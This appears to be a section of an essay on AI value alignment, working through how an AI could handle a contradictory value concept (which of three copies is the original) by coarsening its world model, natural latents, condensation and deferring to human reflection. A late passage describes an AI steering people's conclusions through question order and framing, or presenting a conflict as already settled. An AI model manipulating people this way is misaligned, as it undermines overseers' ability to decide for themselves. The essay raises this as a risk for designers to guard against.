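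These limits matter more when decisions often involve more than one context. A passer-by who checks whether Masha can walk home doesn't need to know her hopes, and an AI in that role could rely on an indexed standard nearly all the time. But a, b and c share one past, one bank account and one set of medical instructions, so an AI that couldn't act across contexts would have to leave most of the important decisions about them to someone else.

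## Coarsening the AI's world model

Keeping separate values for separate contexts gives the AI more variables to track, whereas coarsening simplifies its world model. Designers merge the model's states or variables until it has too few distinctions for the conflicting rules to apply.

### What a merger removes

Suppose designers merge b and c into a single variable, "the pair", which gets one label. The rule for a and b and the rule for a and c now both require that exactly one of a and the pair be the original. Choosing either one as the original satisfies both rules.

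The rule for b and c now requires the pair to have a different label from itself. If designers kept this rule, the contradiction would remain, and the loop test would still give an odd total. The merger removes the contradiction only because they drop the rule, on the grounds that the coarser model no longer distinguishes b from c.

Merging b and c therefore has the same result as repairing the concept by dropping the rule about b and c. But an AI that repairs the concept can still tell people which judgment it overruled, which an AI with only the coarse model can't do because it has no way to express that judgment.

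| Merger | Rule that remains | Labellings it allows |
|---|---|---|
| b and c | Exactly one of a and the pair is the original | Only a is the original, or b and c both are |
| a and c | Exactly one of b and the pair is the original | Only b is the original, or a and c both are |
| a and b | Exactly one of c and the pair is the original | Only c is the original, or a and b both are |
| All three | None | All three are originals, or none is |

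The three smallest mergers are the same size, and the pair rules don't favour any of them. Together they allow exactly the six labellings that break one rule. A designer who picks a merger is choosing which of these labellings to allow, although it may look like a technical decision about how much detail to store.

Merging all three people allows only the two labellings that break every rule. The AI could still distinguish the three from everyone else, so it could keep the savings away from the earlier person's relatives. It couldn't do even that with a model that merges every state of the world into one. Such a model never produces a conflict, but it gives every outcome the same value, so the AI has no reason to prefer any action. Whether a coarsening removes the obstruction is therefore a poor test of it, because the coarsening that discards the most information always passes.

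Designers could instead keep b and c separate and remove the context in which people compare them. The two remaining pairs form a chain, which always glues by Vorob'ev's theorem. If the pair rules hold without exception, the result is the same as merging, because b and c must both differ from a and so must match each other. The results differ if people name exactly one original only 90% of the time. Without the third context, b and c can have different labels only when one of them matches a, which happens in at most 20% of cases, while merging b and c means their labels never differ. People report different labels for b and c 90% of the time, far more often than either approach allows.

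Abramsky and colleagues prove that neither dropping variables nor merging outcomes ever raises the contextual fraction. According to the review *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), later work extended this to a wider set of operations. But merging two people into one variable, unlike merging outcomes, can create an obstruction. Suppose four copies stand in a row, there are two possible labels, and people judge only neighbours, who must have different labels. The labels can alternate along the row. If designers merge the first copy with the last, the row closes into a triangle and no labelling works. Designers should therefore test the rules again after every merger.

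### One model for predicting and another for valuing

An AI that can't tell b from c will predict badly. It won't foresee that b is about to empty c's account, for example. Designers can avoid this by leaving the predictive model alone and coarsening only the model that defines what is valuable. Let q be the function that takes each detailed state s to a coarse state, and let V give the value of each coarse state. The AI then scores an action by

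Σ P(s | action) · V(q(s)), summed over all detailed states s.

The probabilities P use every detail the AI has, while V ignores whatever q merges. (De Blanc's map φ does a similar job, except that it can split one state between several others.)

This AI foresees the theft but doesn't object to it, because the pair has the same amount of money before and after. This indifference is dangerous in a system that searches for the best action. If letting b take everything would save the pair a $10 bank fee, the AI would prefer that, even if c could then no longer pay the rent. More generally, it will accept any change that V ignores in exchange for a tiny gain in something that V counts.

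A better approach is to coarsen one value at a time. The AI could merge b and c when it considers who is the original and keep them apart when it considers wellbeing. It would then give them equal standing as the earlier person's successors but still object when one robs the other. It would lose only the ability to answer questions that depend on the merged distinction alone, such as whether b or c should sign for the account.

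The AI also needs the detailed model to choose its actions. "Pay the pair $1,000" could mean paying b, paying c or dividing the money. If only c is in debt, these payments have different effects, so the coarse model has no single correct prediction and fails the test for causal abstraction.

### Natural latents

Designers would have less to decide if the world favoured some coarsenings over others. Wentworth and Lorell give the most precise account of such a coarsening. Their guarantee that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's depends on three conditions.

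Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable variables, such as two separate regions of space. The first condition, *agreement on observables*, is that Alice's and Bob's models assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.

The next condition is *mediation*. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

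For example, a die's bias mediates between separate rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another. Both agents' latents must mediate, so each has to explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common.

*Redundancy* requires that either observable alone determine the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant in a photograph of it, since any small patch of the frame shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

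Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Suppose the conditions hold exactly, and let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent. We can compute R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed values are independent too. But these values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so R is constant given M.

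This makes the natural latent conditions sufficient for translation. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so if Alice's is redundant, his determines hers. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator, since once we know X₁, no other variable gives us more information about it. To be sure of a translation, Alice therefore needs a latent that is a function of X₁. Bob might use X₂ instead, so her latent must be redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone.

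Any two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other. A natural latent also contains the least information of any mediator and the most information of any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell expect many different systems to represent such variables, especially systems that must pass their predictions through a narrow channel.

Temperature is an example of how much a good coarsening can discard. Countless arrangements of molecules share one temperature, and a model that keeps only the temperature treats them all as the same state. But molecular motion in a gas at equilibrium is so chaotic that the model still keeps almost all the information one chunk of the gas carries about a distant chunk.

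The conditions rarely hold exactly, but the theorem also applies when they hold approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and finds the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, but the median is only approximately redundant, because the batches may disagree if the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and a more careful version of the proof halves this bound. Carol's median is a coarsening of the bias, and anyone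 whose model contains the bias can nearly always recover the median from it.

### Values without a natural latent

The theorem works for every pair of the three copies but still provides no global translation. We can tell from the label of either a or b which of the two is the original, and once we know that, neither label adds any information. So "which of a and b is the original" is a natural latent for that pair, and the other two pairs have natural latents of the same kind.

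However, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob start with the same joint distribution over the observables. The pair rules allow no joint distribution over the labels of a, b and c, so the theorem can't be applied to the three labels together, and natural latents can't remove an obstruction this strong. Wentworth and Lorell take the joint distribution as given and don't discuss cases where none exists.

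Designers could instead look for natural latents in the physical facts about the copies. The AI's model contains all three people, so it does have a joint distribution over their bodies, memories and behaviour. The earlier person's life is probably an approximate natural latent. Anyone could reconstruct much of it from one copy's memories, and once that life is known, one copy's new experiences would be little help in predicting another's. But all three share this variable, so it provides no reason to merge only two of them.

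No other variable could provide one if the copies are statistically alike. There are five ways to group three people: keep them all apart, merge one of the three pairs, or merge everyone. If exchanging the people leaves the joint distribution unchanged, a criterion that uses only that distribution can't rank one pair above another. It can single out only the model that keeps everyone apart, in which the pair rules conflict, or the one that merges everyone, in which no copy differs from the original. A further fact could distinguish one pair from the others. For example, if b and c have shared a flat since the copying while a moved abroad, b and c would be easier to predict together, but few people would think that sharing a flat affects who is the original.

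A coherent value concept may also have no natural latent. Surgeons usually ask for consent, so an operation is normally good evidence that the patient agreed. But if a surgeon operates on someone who refused, the operation and recovery may look ordinary, and only the earlier conversation reveals the refusal. Redundancy fails in the cases the concept of consent is meant to prevent. An AI whose values were limited to natural latents might care whether an operation went well but have no variable for whether the patient wanted it.

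The theorem concerns only whether translation is guaranteed, so a particular AI may still represent consent. Designers would have to examine that AI to find out whether it does.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) looks for a system of latent variables instead of a single variable common to everything. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Each guest arrives with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The aim is to minimise how much text the clerk fetches.

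Suppose a question about fluid mechanics and a question about population dynamics each take five pages to answer, and both answers include the same two pages on differential equations. The table compares three ways to organise these pages.

| Notebooks | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One for each question | 5 | 10 |
| One for everything | 8 | 8 |
| One for the shared pages and one for the rest of each answer | 5 | 8 |

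Only the last arrangement does as well as possible in both cases. Ordinary compression minimises the total length, which can leave the information jumbled. Condensation favours storing what several answers share in a separate notebook with the right tags, and such a notebook works much like a concept.

In the mathematical version, the questions become "given variables", the notebooks become latent variables, and entropy replaces the number of pages. The total entropy of the latents needed to answer a set of questions is at least the joint entropy of the answers. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proves that if two systems of latents are both close to perfect for the same given variables, they must approximately correspond. Two agents who organise their knowledge of the same variables efficiently can therefore translate between their concepts.

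The correspondence isn't always one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat explains that latents match individually under a strong form of condensation if, in both systems, different latents bear on clearly different sets of questions. Otherwise, each latent in one system may be determined by a small group of latents in the other. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, which moves one step up or down at a time. One agent might summarise the walk by its position at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while another might choose different cut points. None of their variables match exactly, but each agent can estimate any of the other's from a few of its own. A value concept could similarly correspond to a few of the AI's variables together, and a designer who looked for a single matching variable would wrongly conclude that the AI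 had no counterpart to the concept.

Condensation also allows variables for information that only some of the observations share. An AI could have one variable for the past that all three copies remember, another for what b and c have experienced together since, and one for each copy's private experiences. It could then recognise what b and c have in common without merging them.

Like natural latents, condensation starts from agreement on a few variables. Demski points out in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that this means agreeing that the variables exist, not agreeing on every question about them. But the theory uses the joint entropy of the answers, so it too requires a joint distribution. The labels of a, b and c therefore can't be the given variables, but the verdicts on the three pairs can be if the same people judge all three. Their answers then have a joint distribution, no matter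 how inconsistent the labels are.

Even so, these verdicts may have no perfect condensation. Demski notes that sometimes none exists, not even approximately, and rankings of the copies are an example of verdicts with no perfect one. Suppose a population is divided equally among the six rankings of a, b and c. One pair verdict contains 1 bit of information, any two contain about 1.92 bits, and all three contain about 2.58. By the usual rule for counting overlaps, a perfect condensation would need a variable for what all three verdicts share, and the amount of information in it would have to be

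3 × 1 − 3 × 1.92 + 2.58 ≈ −0.17 bits.

No variable can contain a negative amount of information, so a perfect condensation is impossible. The ranking isn't a natural latent of the three verdicts either, because no single verdict reveals it. Yet rankings explain all of this population's verdicts and satisfy every pair rule. Designers who accepted only concepts that passed one of these tests exactly would reject the most promising translation of "the original".

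Condensation has an advantage for values because designers choose the questions. If "Did the patient agree?" is on the list, any valid system must contain enough information to answer it, even if nothing else depends on the answer. A concept that matters to people therefore can't disappear just because it is useless for predicting other things. But the resulting coarsening is privileged only relative to the list. If designers leave out the question of how b differs from c, the system might merge them.

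Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and thinks agents can share concepts without there being one correct way to describe the world. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this view, since it gives conditions under which a correct set of latents exists. For values, the dependence on a list of questions leaves some room for Eisenstat's view, because people with different concerns would write different lists.

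### Networks of models

Designers may not have to settle on one level of detail. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, treat every causal model as one subject's imperfect view and consider it a mistake to ask for the single true model. Two subjects can communicate if their models share a coarser abstraction that matches both under interventions. Each subject's knowledge reaches the other only through this abstraction. If the subjects have no direct link, it also passes through the perspective of every subject in between.

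Communication can therefore lose detail that both sides have. If people and an AI both distinguish b from c but communicate through a form that lists only "the earlier person's successors", neither side can find out how the other thinks b and c should be treated.

In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) extend this to networks of models that describe the same system at different levels of detail. Each link has one map that abstracts the finer model into the coarser one and another that embeds the coarser model in the finer one. The network is *consistent* if embedding a coarse description and then abstracting it always returns the original. In their linear setting, the matrix V embeds, its transpose Vᵀ abstracts, and the condition is that VᵀV is the identity matrix.

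Going from the fine model to the coarse one and back may not recover the original values. Suppose the fine model records that b has $4,000 and c has $2,000, while the coarse model records only their total of $6,000. Embedding the total in the fine model divides it evenly, giving each $3,000, and abstracting again returns $6,000. (The matrices in the paper would also rescale these amounts.) The network is consistent, but anyone who relied on the coarse model would no longer know how much b and c each had.

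Consistency on each link doesn't ensure much agreement across the network. In one example, a model with three variables is linked to two coarser models with two variables each. Both links are consistent, and both coarser models start as exact summaries of the finest one. But each coarser model corresponds to a plane in the finest model's three-dimensional space, and the two planes meet only in a line. D'Acunto and colleagues had the models repeatedly mix their probabilities with those of their neighbours. After 100 steps, the network had settled and all three models agreed, but the only variation left in any of them was along that line.

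Reaching full agreement therefore removed most of the finest model's detail. For values, designers need only the coarse model to summarise the fine one accurately. D'Acunto and colleagues call this *smoothness* and measure it by how far the abstracted fine model is from the coarse one. An AI could keep its detailed model for predictions, use a separate coarse one for a particular value, and check smoothness whenever its predictions change.

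A quick variance check can also rule out some coarsenings. If a fine model has two uncorrelated variables with variances of 1 and 4, a single coarse variable can summarise them in this framework only if its variance is between 1 and 4. More generally, the paper gives a range for the variance in each independent direction of variation in the coarse model. A coarsening can pass this check and still be invalid.

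D'Acunto and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data and on a trading system with five agents, where it is fairly clear what a summary should preserve. Investors, for example, may care only about a portfolio's total return. For a value concept, designers first have to know which differences people care about, and they can't learn this from tests of consistency and smoothness. For example, the total savings of b and c would pass both tests but would not change if b robbed c.

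## Deferring to human reflection

Designers can't use consistency tests to learn which differences people care about, but people can sometimes tell them. An AI that finds a conflict in a value concept can therefore ask people to reflect on it and then act on what they decide. They might drop the concept of "the original", split it, keep separate meanings for separate pairs, or decide that the difference between b and c doesn't matter. Deferring leaves the choice among the other responses to people, without establishing which one is right.

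### The procedure

The AI first has to detect the conflict by testing both its local translations and people's judgments. If only the translations conflict, people don't need to revise their judgments.

If people's judgments conflict, the AI shows them which ones conflict, in terms they already use. For the copies, it could list the three pair rules, explain that no labelling satisfies them all, and describe what would happen to the savings under each labelling that breaks only one. People then revise their judgments. They could give up a rule, explain that they were comparing claims all along, or answer that they don't know. The AI translates the revised judgments and tests them again.

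It needs the second test because a revision can work for the known cases and fail on the next one. Suppose people give up the rule for b and c and settle on a as the only original. The machine then makes a fourth copy, d, and people judge that exactly one of a and d is the original, and exactly one of b and d. Since a is the original, d must be a copy. But b is a copy, so d must be the original, and people have to start reflecting again.

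### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers already handle conflicting judgments in a similar way. John Rawls called the method *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person looks for principles that account for their judgments and adjusts both until the two agree. In the "wide" version, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favour, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics.

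Rawls accepts only "considered" judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose. That rules out the judgments of a, b and c when they claim the savings. Asking the earlier person before they enter the machine would be better, although they have a stake in the answer too.

Daniels adds that a background theory should have some support of its own. Someone might defend the pair rule by saying that a person can have only one future. If their only reason to believe this is that exactly one of any two copies must be the original, the theory gives no further support to the judgment it is supposed to justify.

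Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the course of their reflection may affect where they end up, but he set the problem aside. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests finding the point at which two equilibria diverged and asking which decision was better there. If neither decision was better, both equilibria may be equally justified. The method has no rule for what to do while equilibria differ, so a bank that has to pay somebody cannot use it to decide whom to pay.

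### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, he wants box B. It is much harder to predict what Fred would want after years of education.

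Yudkowsky describes three ways a prediction of someone's wishes can be shaky. *Spread* means the result is random or too hard to predict. *Muddle* means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. The copies cause muddle, because every labelling breaks a rule that people hold. If people's reflection could end at any of several labellings, there is also spread.

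If spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky denies that the proposal assumes people's wishes would agree, although some readers have inferred this from its name. He explains that the AI should act only on the parts that are coherent. Where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them.

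An AI that predicts what people would conclude on reflection could mistake its own conclusions for theirs. Yudkowsky thinks someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because humans predict each other badly and like to interfere. He adds that different precautions apply to an AI. For the copies, I expect prediction to be most useful for finding good questions for people to answer.

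The blog post *CEV* argues that more extrapolation makes agreement harder. A Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, yet each might find the other's ideal world a hell. The post suggests first finding what people agree on, then extrapolating from that. People would then decide who can sign for the account before asking what personal identity is. A commenter objects that everyday agreement is agreement in behaviour, which social pressure enforces, and that values converge much more slowly. If so, an arrangement for the account might not last once copying became common.

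### How the order of questions decides the answer

Suppose someone answers the questions about a, b and c one pair at a time and treats every answer as final. After two pairs, all three people have labels, and the two people in the last pair always have the same label. The choice of the last pair therefore decides which rule the answerer gives up. The first answer then decides between the two labellings that break only that rule.

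The table shows the result of each order. The person follows their own leaning on the first pair, and the pair rule determines their answer on the second. In one column, they lean towards a over b, b over c, and a over c, which is a ranking. In the other, they lean towards c over a instead of a over c, so their leanings form a circle.

| Order of the pairs | Originals if the leanings form a ranking | Originals if the leanings form a circle |
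|---|---|---|
| a–b, b–c, a–c | a and c | a and c |
| b–c, a–b, a–c | b | b |
| a–b, a–c, b–c | a | a |
| a–c, a–b, b–c | a | b and c |
| a–c, b–c, a–b | a and b | c |
| b–c, a–c, a–b | a and b | a and b |

When a person's leanings are circular, the six orders lead to the six different labellings that break one rule. Even someone with a clear ranking can reach four different results. In the first row, they call c an original and b a copy, although they lean towards b over c.

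Order also matters in the simulation in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). Ten simulated agents each started with a rule for classifying cases and with intuitions about some of those cases. When a rule and an intuition clashed, an agent could ignore the intuition, change the rule's central example, make the rule stricter or looser, or postpone the case. Every agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but unless the agents had a lot in common, they reached close to ten different ones.

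The simulated agents did much better when they started from the same rule, resolved clashes in the same way, prioritized the same features, had the same number of intuitions and met the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much. But their agents never talked to each other or reopened a case they had classified. Real people can do both, so the simulation may make reflection look more fragile than it is.

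*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a different formal model. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter describe it, a reasoner sees every sentence from the start and trades off how well a theory accounts for their commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how far the commitments have moved from where they began. An AI can do something similar by showing people all three pairs before it records any answer. This removes the effect of the order in which people see the pairs, but it doesn't break the tie between the six labellings.

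A ranking avoids both problems, because someone who ranks the copies can answer the three questions in any order without contradicting themselves. The order matters only because the answers become labels.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

Most of the evidence on whether discussion makes judgments fit together concerns groups. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues analysed nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of people, invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts who disagree with each other, and then repeat the survey.

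List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. For example, three sources of electricity can be placed on a line from coal, which is cheap and dirty, through gas, which is cleaner and costs more, to wind, which is cleanest and costs most. Someone who likes coal best fits this line only if they prefer gas to wind, while someone who likes gas best can rank the other two either way. If everybody's ranking fits the same line, majority votes between pairs can't form a cycle in which coal beats gas, gas beats wind and wind beats coal.

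The score rose by 0.101 on average. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was for a plan to share property taxes among the towns around New Haven. The score fell for Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, from 0.828 to 0.776. The table groups the issues by how much attention they had received before the poll. The last two columns leave out three of the seven low-attention issues because there were too few factual questions about them to measure knowledge.

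| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average change in score | Change among participants who knew more afterwards | Change among those who knew less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

Agreement on the best option rose for only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, though participants seem to have agreed more about what the dispute was.

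The discussions themselves probably caused much of the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. In each group, the score for taxes rose mostly or entirely in the period that included its discussion of taxes.

This is indirect evidence about value concepts, though. The polls measure how well different people's rankings fit together, so they can't show whether reflection would resolve a conflict within one person. Six of the nine polls were also about electricity in Texas. Still, deliberation might help a community that disagreed about which copy should control the savings. People might come to see the positions as lying on a line, from caring most about the earlier person's body to caring most about the memories. Majority votes would then be less likely to form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Someone who thought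 the money should go to whoever needed it most might not fit on that line.

### Distinctions that people don't yet draw

People can't reflect on a difference they haven't noticed, and an AI may mistake their not noticing it for not caring about it. Rane and colleagues studied this mistake in an early experiment with small mazes in 2023. The mazes contained blocks with notches, lighter squares that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers treated every block as solid, so they often went to a yellow goal because the pink goal they preferred seemed out of reach.

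A program that inferred only what the walker wanted concluded with confidence, but wrongly, that this walker preferred yellow. A second program, which also considered whether the walker understood notches, inferred the preference correctly. When Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preferred goal in this difficult case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones.

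The researchers had told the second program which concept might be missing, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. But the experiment suggests a precaution. Suppose c lacks the earlier person's memories of the final week. If people treat b and c alike, the AI should find out whether they know about the missing week before it concludes that the week doesn't matter to them.

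It is harder to know when a case requires people to make a decision about the concept itself. Suppose researchers built a tool for *automated ontology identification*, which would learn a concept from cases that people can label and then find the same concept in the AI's world model. Suppose the tool never answered "yes" wrongly and always found at least one correct "yes" beyond the labelled cases. Researchers could add its new answers to the labels and run it again. If they could keep doing this, a small set of easy labels would eventually settle every case, including those where people must first decide what they want the concept to mean. But the original labels contained no information about that decision.

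Such a tool may still be possible. The process might stop early, for example because the AI's model contained nothing more that was useful. But a tool that stops in the right place may need a lot of information about what people value. If a robotic surgeon rebuilt a pet dog as its own mirror image, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A diamond rebuilt the same way would be as good as the original. To detect that "healthy" needs a second look here and "diamond" doesn't, the tool needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

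One reply is that the tool could answer "unclear" in strange cases, and the AI could then aim for situations where the answer is clear. That works if the tool can detect the strange cases. A failed gluing test identifies some of them by revealing a contradiction, which requires no knowledge of values. The test would miss the dog case, because "healthy" extends to it without contradiction but gives the wrong answer.

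*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can align their values. The dog example suggests that this order can't be strict. People can agree on a concept first in familiar cases, but in unfamiliar ones they may have to work out what they value to say what the concept covers.

### The AI's influence on the result

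The AI finds the conflict, describes it and chooses the order of the questions, so it can steer people without telling them anything false. If it knew that someone's leanings about the copies were circular, it could get any of the six labellings by changing the order of its questions. List and colleagues describe a similar danger in voting, where whoever sets the order of the votes may be able to choose the winner if the majority's preferences are circular.

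Careful thought does little to stop the order and wording of cases from influencing people's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study in which both influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that people who know about such effects can correct for them, but to do so they need to know which order and wording others saw.

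Designers can find out how much the order matters by varying it. Suppose they give each of the six orders in the table to an equal number of people who all rank a above b above c. Then a will be an original in five-sixths of the results, b in half and c in one-sixth, which recovers the ranking. If the people instead all have the same circular leanings, each copy will be an original in half of the results, a difference designers could not see if they used only one order.

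Random order does not correct slanted wording. The deliberative polls used balanced briefing materials, competing experts and moderators trained not to push participants towards any option. Designers could copy this by having different people, or separately trained systems, write the case for each labelling and identify which pair rule that labelling breaks. They should also avoid rewarding an AI for resolving such questions quickly, since it might learn to present a conflict as though people had already settled it.

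### Acting before people decide

Until people decide, the AI can limit itself to actions acceptable under every surviving translation. In the case of the copies, it can keep the earlier person's account open and protect it from thieves, because all six labellings that break one rule include an original.

Each of a, b and c is an original in only three of the six labellings, so no payment to one person passes the test. The AI also may not permanently deprive any of them of their claim, because each might turn out to be an original. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an AI should be quicker to prevent things than to bring them about, but it also leaves the money unpaid.

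Freezing the account can also do harm. Suppose it holds $10,000 and c will be evicted this week without $1,000 for rent. Refusing to pay is wrong under the three labellings that give c a share, so the AI should check waiting against all six labellings, as it would any other option. It could lend c the $1,000 and deduct it from c's share later. If people then decide that c is a copy, and c can't repay the loan, the originals lose a tenth of the savings, whereas c loses a home if the AI waits. The AI can compare these losses using a concept of wellbeing, which isn't in dispute, without deciding who is the original.

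Some choices have no such middle option. Suppose b is unconscious after an accident and needs an operation within an hour, but the earlier person left medical instructions refusing it. Operating violates the instructions if they apply to b, and waiting lets b die for no reason if they don't. Each option is right under some labellings and wrong under others, and neither can be reversed. People would have to settle such a case in advance, most simply by asking the earlier person before the copying whether the instructions should apply to everyone who comes out of the machine.

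Waiting can also favour one side. If a lives in the earlier person's house during the reflection, b and c can't use it, and a has a reason to keep raising new questions. Designers could set a deadline, after which the AI divides everything equally. That would limit the delay, but anyone who expected a decision to give them less than a third would then have a reason to delay it until the deadline.
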